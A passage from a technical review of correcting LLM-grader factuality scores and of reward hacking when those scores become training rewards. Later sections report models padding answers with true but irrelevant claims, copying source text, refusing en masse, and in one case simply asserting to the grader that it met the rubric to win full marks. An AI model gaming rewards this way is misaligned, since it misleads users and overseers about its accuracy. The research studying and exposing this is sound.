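$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda(\bar{g}_{\text{large}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

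Here $\bar{y}$ is the human error rate in the sample, and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are the grader's rates in the large set and the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value for this example is about 0.6, which gives 10.75 + 0.6 × (12.5 − 13) = 10.45%. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ moves towards 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels, a fallback that the Rogan–Gladen formula lacks.

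The method needs a fresh human sample for each system. It also assumes that the sample resembles the material in the large set, and Lee and colleagues show that its estimates can be biased when the sample doesn't. Suppose a developer estimates the correction on hard prompts, where the system gets 10% of claims wrong and the grader reports 12.5%. On easier prompts, the true rate is 6% and the grader reports 9.5%, so subtracting the same 2.5 points gives 7%, one point too high. Rogan–Gladen would give exactly 6% if the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets of prompts. Fiedler's biology results show that this condition can fail badly when the systems differ.

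### What the corrections cost in precision

When the human sample matches the large set, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance in large samples is always lower, unless the grader is perfect. In their simulations with weak graders, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

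The methods were also tested on estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, as a proportion between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and only 10% of the human labels, about 40 to 50 per comparison, were available for correction. The 90% intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. Intervals from the raw scores were narrower, but in some comparisons they never contained the true value. Judging preferences is a different task from checking facts, though the statistical problem is the same.

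Fiedler's biology test shows that PPI++ can also give inaccurate estimates of the gap between two systems. With Mistral Large as the grader, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval did not include the true value.

Another approach accepts a small bias in exchange for less random variation. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), Shen, Balashankar and colleagues estimate the error rate, the grader's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together, keeping the last two within ranges suggested by the human labels. This method reduced mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats answers separately according to the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The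 gains were largest when there were few human labels.

### How many human labels?

Without a grader, estimating an error rate near 10% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

randomly chosen claims. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid their fact-checkers, that would cost $2,880 for each system.

The number of claims needed rises quickly when error rates are small or the systems being compared have similar rates. Estimating a 1% error rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 claims. If System A's error rate is 10% and System B's is 6%, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result takes about 720 claims from each system. If the rates were 10% and 9%, it would take about 13,500 from each.

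These figures all assume that claims are independent. Claims from the same answer often share a source of error, such as confusion between two people with the same name, so 20 claims from one answer provide less information than one claim from each of 20 answers. Many factuality scores are also averages over answers, while people label individual claims. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in search engines, where people judge single documents but the score applies to a whole query.

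A grader reduces the number of human labels needed only if its flags match real errors closely enough. $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, measures how closely they match, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. For System A and the grader in the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.46. The following table shows how many human labels each method would need to estimate System A's error rate to within 3 points, if the grader had also labelled an unlimited number of other claims.

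| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 446 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 275 |
| PPI++ | about 206 |

If each system needs a new random sample, Rogan–Gladen takes more human labels than estimating accuracy from human labels alone. It can still save labels if several systems can safely share one calibration set. Lee and colleagues reduce its uncertainty by running a small pilot, then collecting more labels of whichever type, correct or incorrect, adds most to the uncertainty, but that would barely help in this example.

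Adding automated labels can't reduce the number of human labels a study needs below a certain minimum. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), Kim treats the human labels as the quantity to be estimated and the automated ones as supporting data. A study that would need $n^*$ human labels without a grader needs at least $n^*(1 - \rho^2)$ with one, however many items the grader labels. If $\rho^2$ is 0.7 and $n^*$ is 200, 2,000 automated labels reduce the requirement to 65, and no number of them would reduce it below 60.

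Kim also calculates the savings from having people label more of the items on which the grader is unreliable. The savings reach about 13% when $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for another, but barely exceed 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. The calculation depends on an estimate of $\rho^2$ from earlier data, so a pilot study that overestimates $\rho^2$ would leave the main study with too few human labels.

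### Grading a system as good as the grader

Automated grading saves the fewest human labels on the newest systems, where developers most want the savings. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a grader is right no more often than the system it judges, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5. In that case, an unbiased correction based on random samples can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the grader mislabels 100 of the 1,000. In the best case, the grader catches every real error and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, of which only half are wrong, and human labels are still needed to establish that share. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so each human label combined with the grader's scores is as informative as 1.8 human labels alone. If the grader instead misses 50 errors and raises 50 false alarms, that figure falls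 to 1.25.

The maximum factor by which a grader can reduce human labelling grows in proportion to its accuracy advantage over the system. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the system can cut the number of human labels to a quarter at best. To cut it to a tenth, the grader would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system. If the system has a 1% error rate, the grader could mislabel at most two claims in 1,000.

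An unchanged grader therefore becomes less useful as systems improve. When 10% of claims are wrong, the grader in the running example nearly halves the number of human labels needed. At 1%, $\rho^2$ falls from 0.46 to 0.10, and the grader reduces that number by only about a tenth.

In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that experts had compared, the possible saving with yes-or-no grading was below a factor of two in almost every case. The exception was when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the grader's confidence instead of a yes-or-no label helped somewhat, but the saving was still below a factor of two for the best systems.

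The proof doesn't cover tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Factuality grading can be such a task when the grader has a reference answer or the right source passage and the system answered from memory. The limit applies more clearly when the grader has to rely on its own knowledge, or when the system being graded has the same search tools. Whether a grader has an advantage needs to be measured for each new system.

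### When there is nothing to correct

The Rogan–Gladen correction works only if a check's flags contain some information about real errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check whose results contained none. The check was a quality gate, which decides whether a conversation passes, in an AI system that the company Lumivate had built to take food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Across the project, reviewers found problems such as items in the cart that the customer had not ordered and confirmed orders that did not go through.

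When the apparent error rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is $sp - 1$, which can't be positive, so the corrected estimate is zero or less for any grader that beats chance. If the gate catches no errors and raises no false alarms, J is also zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Prediction-powered inference could still produce an estimate from a random sample reviewed by humans, but the gate would contribute nothing to it.

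The result is weak evidence of how well language models detect errors, because the gate did not use the quality scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the system crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A separate language-model grader scored whether the system understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The grader could also note suspected bugs, and it wrote 125 such notes across 220 conversations, but none affected whether a conversation passed the gate. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The grader had no category for such problems and filed 113 of them under brand voice.

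This is also one company's system, the test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The case is better evidence about how to interpret a count of zero flagged errors than about how often graders fail. When a gate flags nothing, that result doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate until someone has tested the gate. By contrast, if people checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, the error rate would probably be below about 3%.

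### Conditions for comparing systems

People should label answers from every system in the comparison, because the grader's specificity can differ between systems. The answers should be a random sample of those the grader scores, not a convenient set from an earlier test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. These are minimums for the statistics to work, but 30 labels can be far too few to estimate sensitivity. At an error rate of 10%, a sample of 30 claims contains only about three errors.

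Developers also need separate data for improving the grader. If they adjust the grader's instructions after reading the disagreements in the human sample, the grader will look better on that sample than on other data, and the correction will be too small.

Scores need the correction even when agreement is good. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems with no real difference, where a sound test should report a significant difference 5% of the time. Tests on raw scores reported one about 37% of the time with yes-or-no labels and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement while allowing for chance, and 0.81 is often described as "almost perfect". On rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was high. A grader with little random error can still slightly favour one system, and with so little noise, that small bias looks significant.

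Dobi and colleagues are less strict. They report uncorrected figures until the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or until the difference between the model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change they need to detect. This is reasonable for tracking one measure over time with regular human checks, but riskier for comparing two systems that write differently.

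A published comparison should give the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals, and say whether the systems shared a calibration set. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between systems, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. Arawjo's threshold for $\rho^2$ helps decide whether to use the grader. At 0.4 or above, adding the grader makes the human sample as informative as one about one and a half times its size. Below 0.2, the grader adds so little that one might as well use the human labels alone.

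The gap between the systems' scores also has to be larger than the uncertainty that remains after correction, including uncertainty about both the grader and the sample of answers. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompts in the sample. A system that makes fewer errors in biographies may make more in medical answers, and scores from a grader calibrated on biographies can't establish which system is safer for patients.

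## What happens when the score becomes a training reward?

Correcting a grader's average score works only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration sample as on the answers being scored. Training a model on the score undermines that condition because it shifts the model's writing towards whatever the grader overrates.

Suppose 10% of a model's claims are wrong. Of these, 80% are plain errors, and the grader catches 95% of them. The other 20% are sentences taken from a source with one detail altered, and the grader catches only 20% of them. Its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, so it catches errors in 8% of all claims. Training reduces plain errors first, because they usually lower the reward and altered details usually don't. Suppose 10% of claims are still wrong after training, but now 20% of the errors are plain and 80% are altered details.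 Sensitivity falls to 0.35, and the grader catches errors in only 3.5% of all claims. The score has improved by 4.5 points with no change in the model's actual error rate.

Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. The model need not intend to deceive, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. Reward hacking can happen even when the grader judges every claim correctly, because the score can still leave out something that matters to the reader, such as whether the claims answer the question.

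### The first factuality rewards

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore's judgements to train small Llama models, a method they called FactTune. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher FActScore was marked as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the preferred texts more likely and the others less likely. On 59 other people, the trained Llama-2 model made 2.0 errors per biography, compared with 5.2 for a version trained only to imitate the sample biographies. It also made more correct claims (17.1 against 12.2), so it did not become more precise by saying less.

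The researchers also hired people to check whether the older Llama-1 had really improved. On biographies, FActScore rose by 25 points and human-rated accuracy by 26. On medical questions, FActScore rose by 27 points but human-rated accuracy by only 18. Most of the gain was real, but the score overstated the medical improvement by about half.

A biography needs little besides facts, but a general assistant has other things to get right. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual rewards for helpfulness favour long, detailed answers, which contain more false claims. Training on more accurate text did not solve this. Biographies by Llama-2 7B scored 39.1 on FActScore when the model wrote from memory and 55.4 when it could read retrieved passages. After DPO training to prefer the biographies written with retrieval, the model's score from memory fell to 23.5, probably because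 the training had taught it to state things it did not know. Training instead on the best biographies it had written from memory raised the score slightly, from 39.1 to 41.6.

FLAME uses the model's own answers for prompts that call for facts, and it has separate rewards for following instructions and for factuality. Llama-2 70B scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore when trained with FLAME than with the ordinary procedure. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, its answers won 51.2% of the time, so the added accuracy did not seem to reduce helpfulness.

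### Precision, detail and relevance

These researchers fixed their DPO preference pairs before training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers and receiving new scores, which gives it more opportunity to find a grader's weaknesses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) applied online reinforcement learning to long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Their algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples four answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. To make this practical, they cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

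Their reward has three terms. With S supported claims out of T in total,

$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

The first term is close to precision, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, J is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

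An answer can raise the first term by adding claims that are true but off-topic. With four relevant, true claims, it earns 4/5 = 0.80. If it adds 16 true but off-topic claims, it earns 20/21 = 0.95. Precision is 100% in both cases, but the 1 in the denominator matters less in a longer answer.

More generally, adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term whenever the claim's chance of being marked supported exceeds the term's current value, S/(1+T). A specific fact about an obscure person may not meet that condition, but a widely known fact about the person's profession almost always will. Chen and colleagues saw this in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long, accurate account of immigration law.

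The judge is meant to prevent this. The researchers tested the terms in different combinations. The win rate in the table is the share of prompts where GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. All figures are averages over six sets of prompts.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
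| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training with the precision term alone improved both factuality figures, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model more than half the time. Adding the detail term produced the highest precision but also the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues traced this model's high scores to general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

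Adding the relevance judge to the precision term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The researchers used this version, with no detail term, as their main model.

Adding the judge doesn't fully remove the incentive to pad. With μ = 0.1, even if the judge rejects the padding, the answer with four relevant claims scores at most 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, while the padded answer scores 0.95. If λ is also 0.1, the detail term gives the padded answer another 0.14, which is more than the 0.10 the judge controls. That fits the fall in the win rate to 45.7% in the last row.

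The evidence for the relevance judge also comes entirely from automated graders. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, which guards against quirks of one model. But both models followed VeriScore's rules, so the evaluation shares any flaw in those rules, including that they don't account for relevance. GPT-4o's preference reflects overall helpfulness and doesn't count off-topic claims. The researchers did no human validation, citing cost.

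### An independent test of five methods

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five ways of training for factuality. The five include FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues, which the reproduction calls FactGRPO. The other three work as follows:

- **FactAlign** uses SAFE to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
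- **KnowRL** rewards a model for answering short questions correctly and gives it a smaller reward for declining.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds that estimate to the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly.

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, and none fully reproduced its published results. FLAME improved FActScore on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6, and its win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. The researchers had to replace its reward models, which were never released, and its judge, which had been retired, so the substitutes may explain part of the gap. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on F1@100, but the version the researchers trained without the original recipe's general-purpose data lost 2.6 points.

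They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and gave every version the same tests. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions. VeriScore graded long answers, including about 490 biographies.

| Method | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision |
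|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method substantially improved on the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared only after a language model had filtered out irrelevant claims. One was in FAITH's precision on biographies, which is meaningless because its typical biography was about three words long. The other, a rise of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies, was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

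#### What the rewards paid for

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the methods rewarded length, format or brevity instead of factuality. FAITH was trained on short reference answers, and its reward model accepted any prediction that appeared in the reference answer, so one word could be enough. FactGRPO's reward required a particular format, which its model used in 83% of biographies but in under 1% of TruthfulQA answers. When the researchers scored every model's answers with every method's reward, the untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's own on FLAME's reward. FactGRPO scored highest on its own reward, but only because every other model failed the format check.

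They also found that a version of FactGRPO trained without the relevance judge exploited the loophole in the first term. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the first term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

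Such examples show that padding can increase the reward, but not that training caused more padding here. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4.1 points and the untrained model's by 6.8. On long answers to general factual requests, however, FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model, 15.3 points compared with 12.7.

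#### Changes in measurement

Changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than any training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. With web evidence, precision varied by only seven points among the models that wrote long answers.

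FLAME and FactGRPO also moved up the ranking, from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same answers by choosing a different source of evidence. Raising K from 5 to 29 also lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33, and using a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels.

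#### The audit of 300 claims

Two of the researchers then checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. For 78% of the claims, they agreed on whether web evidence supported the claim. When they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

On claims where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They also confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels from the language model used as a filter and 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. Precision was therefore probably higher than reported, and the loss from irrelevant claims smaller. Because the sample contained equal shares of each combination of labels, these percentages don't give VeriScore's accuracy on an ordinary answer.

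The audit found that when VeriScore accepted a claim, the evidence nearly always supported it. This helps explain how the reward fails, since padding like that in the Suarez biography can earn reward without any grading error. The claims are true, and the first term ignores relevance.

#### How far the null result reaches

The common test used one model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained only a small set of added weights. Each method had a single training run, often much shorter than the original. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number. In its original setting, this run raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. The smaller training budget could explain the difference, so the reproduction does not refute the result of Chen and colleagues, but that result still lacks independent confirmation.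 The reproduction does show that the method does not produce the published gain with this much less training.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all five papers about the discrepancies. Only the FAITH team had replied when the study appeared. They supplied data for a final correction stage that the reproduction had left out, and confirmed that they had lost the settings needed to run it on Llama-3.

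### A grader that errs and a rubric that omits

A better grader can reduce reward hacking if the current one misapplies the scoring rules, but it may not help if the rules themselves leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, such as mentioning a drug's main side effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

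Before training, the GPT-4o-mini grader wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria, according to the panel's majority. During training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Typical mistakes were crediting an answer that made only one of two required points, inferring a statement that the answer never made, or crediting an answer for being on the right general topic.

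The stronger grader greatly reduced these errors. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits on medical questions and 19% to 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

Even a grader that applies its rubric correctly can miss qualities the rubric leaves out. After a model was trained with the strong grader, three judge models using the rubrics preferred its answers to medical questions on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

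The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Training made answers longer and increased the number of incorrect claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent this. They trained each configuration only once, and the panel consists of language models, which may miss the same errors as the graders.

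The researchers also propose a way to stop training before the grader's errors take over. They compare the probability the model assigns to a good answer with and without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The gap could therefore replace an expensive panel as a signal to stop. But it can't reveal what a rubric leaves out, because it measures only how well the model has learned that rubric.

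*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder grader error, in which a model earned rewards by stating that it had met the rubric. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model described the derivation it was supposed to give, then stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it full marks. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that empty phrases raised scores from the graders they tested, but in this case training had taught the model to use such phrases regularly. Keyword searches flagged this kind of language in 75.2% of its answers.

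When the researchers regraded the flagged answers, telling the same grader not to credit claims of compliance, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This model had begun by imitating fixed answers from a teacher that could see the rubric. For another model, the teacher instead gave word-by-word guidance on the model's own answers. Only 1.7% of that model's answers were flagged, and regrading barely changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). The different start seems to have prevented this trick, but the keyword search used to flag answers could have missed tricks that nobody thought to look for.

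### Copying and the repairs that moved the problem

Scores that compare an answer with supplied documents also have a loophole, because a sentence copied from a document is almost certain to be supported by it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. In one set of human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked evidence, compared with only 1.9% of those they copied.

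At these rates, an answer that copies 40% of its sentences has an expected score of 0.6 × 87.8 + 0.4 × 98.1 = 91.9%, and an answer that copies everything has an expected score of 98.1%. Copying everything therefore raises the reward by six points, even if the grader makes no mistakes and the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on this reward and tried two common fixes: a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, and a penalty for copying. In the table, empty sentences are those that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows the share of short reference answers that the responses contained.

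| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model copied nearly twice as much and its answers shrank to about a fifth of their original length. Each penalty blocked one easy way to get a high score but left others. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers had less content. With the penalty on copying, the model copied less but refused most questions.

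Part of the problem is that GRPO rewards or penalises an answer as a whole, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the ones that the model wrote itself and that the passages supported.

Pham and colleagues therefore moved the reward to single sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. The method compares each sentence with every other sentence sampled for the same question. Across 20 combinations of model and test set, this lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals did not exceed the untrained models' levels by more than a small margin in any combination.

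This repair has better evidence than most because people checked some of the results. Annotators found 24.8% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the untrained model. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, they preferred the trained model 22 times and the untrained model 12 times, with the rest tied.

The method still has gaps. It detects copying by matching strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. In most settings, though, the models produced fewer near-copies after training. The method gives no credit for declining to answer, so the models declined less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer. In some uses, such as quoting a contract, the reader may want copied text.

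### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or admit that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that most tests encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than declining whenever p is above zero. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would, on average, earn 20 points by guessing every time and make 80 false statements.

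Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training text. The researchers prove that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but developers also want good results on popular tests, and nine of the ten tests the researchers examined gave no credit for declining. They argue that adding a test for hallucination would do little while the main tests still reward guessing.

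They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 75%, the model that guesses on 100 questions would expect 20 − 80 × 3 = −220 points, so it would do better to decline them all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published a later version of the argument in *Nature*.

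KnowRL uses such a rule in training. The part of its reward that judges the answer gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each gives 1, 0 and −2, which is the proposed rule with a threshold of two-thirds. A small model's confidence in an obscure fact is rarely that high, so declining is usually its best choice. In four of the training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. In another run, which used the paper's preparatory training and a lower learning rate, it refused only 0.2%, so the outcome depends on more than the scoring rule.

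In a test of KnowRL's released model, its SimpleQA score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But that score excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93%. Out of 500 questions, correct answers fell from nine to two, and wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. Someone who is better off with no answer than a false one would welcome that change. The published score doesn't show the drop in either correct or wrong answers, and it makes it look as if the model has learned more facts.

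A reward can also encourage a model to state its confidence honestly without encouraging silence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states a confidence q along with its answer. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the reward is that score minus its squared difference from q, a penalty known as the Brier score. A model with a 20% chance of being right gets an expected reward of −0.6 if it claims certainty and 0.04 if it states 20%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model has no reason to give one. The expected reward is highest when the model gives its best guess and states how uncertain it is.

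Both rules suit questions with one answer that a grader can check against a reference. They are harder to apply to a biography with 25 claims. The OpenAI framework treats a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. Even if 97% of claims were true and errors were independent, only 47% of such biographies would be free of errors, so a model with a 50% threshold should refuse to write them. Applying the penalty to each claim would avoid this, but training would again depend on software that extracts and judges claims, with the loopholes that brings.

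## How do AI companies check their factuality graders?

Anyone can test a published grader such as VeriScore on their own data, but outsiders can't test the graders that AI companies use internally. Most of the evidence about those internal graders therefore comes from the companies' own documents, mainly the system cards published with new models.

### The 75% figure

OpenAI described one check in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. It collected prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used a language model with web access as a grader to look for major and minor errors in the answers. People then independently judged claims the grader had extracted, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. In a manual review of the disagreements, OpenAI found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence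 in using the grader.

This is evidence that the grader's labels have some value and that human mistakes explain some of the disagreement, but it is not enough to calculate the grader's sensitivity or specificity. OpenAI doesn't report the sample size, describe the reviewers or separate the results by subject or model. The 95% margin of error on the 75% figure would be more than eight points either way if people checked 100 claims, and about two if they checked 2,000. A grader could also do well on history and badly on medicine and still reach 75% overall.

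The 75% agreement figure is hard to reconcile with the error rates in the same card. The grader found errors in 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims. If people had checked 1,000 ordinary claims from GPT-4o, 75% agreement would mean they disagreed with the grader on 250. The grader would flag only 129 claims, so even if people rejected all of those flags, the other 121 disagreements would have to be claims that people marked wrong and the grader approved. That doesn't fit well with a grader that finds errors people miss. And if people had found errors at about the same rate as the grader did, a grader that approved every claim would have agreed with them 87% of the time.

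The most likely explanation is that the sample contained more flagged claims than ordinary answers do. That is a sensible way to study a grader's flags, but it would mean the 75% doesn't measure the grader's accuracy on ordinary ChatGPT answers.

Looking only at disagreements between the grader and the reviewer also misses some errors. Nobody rechecked false claims that both had approved, and no person judged claims that the grader failed to extract.

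OpenAI used the grader mainly to compare models. It reported that gpt-5-thinking's share of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, and gpt-5-main's was 26% lower than GPT-4o's. The share of responses with at least one major error was 78% and 44% lower, respectively. o3's share of wrong claims was 12.7%, so a 65% reduction gives about 4.4%, a gap of about eight percentage points. Under the worst-case bound of Dorner and colleagues, 75% agreement guarantees that two models are ranked correctly only if the gap between them is above 50 points.

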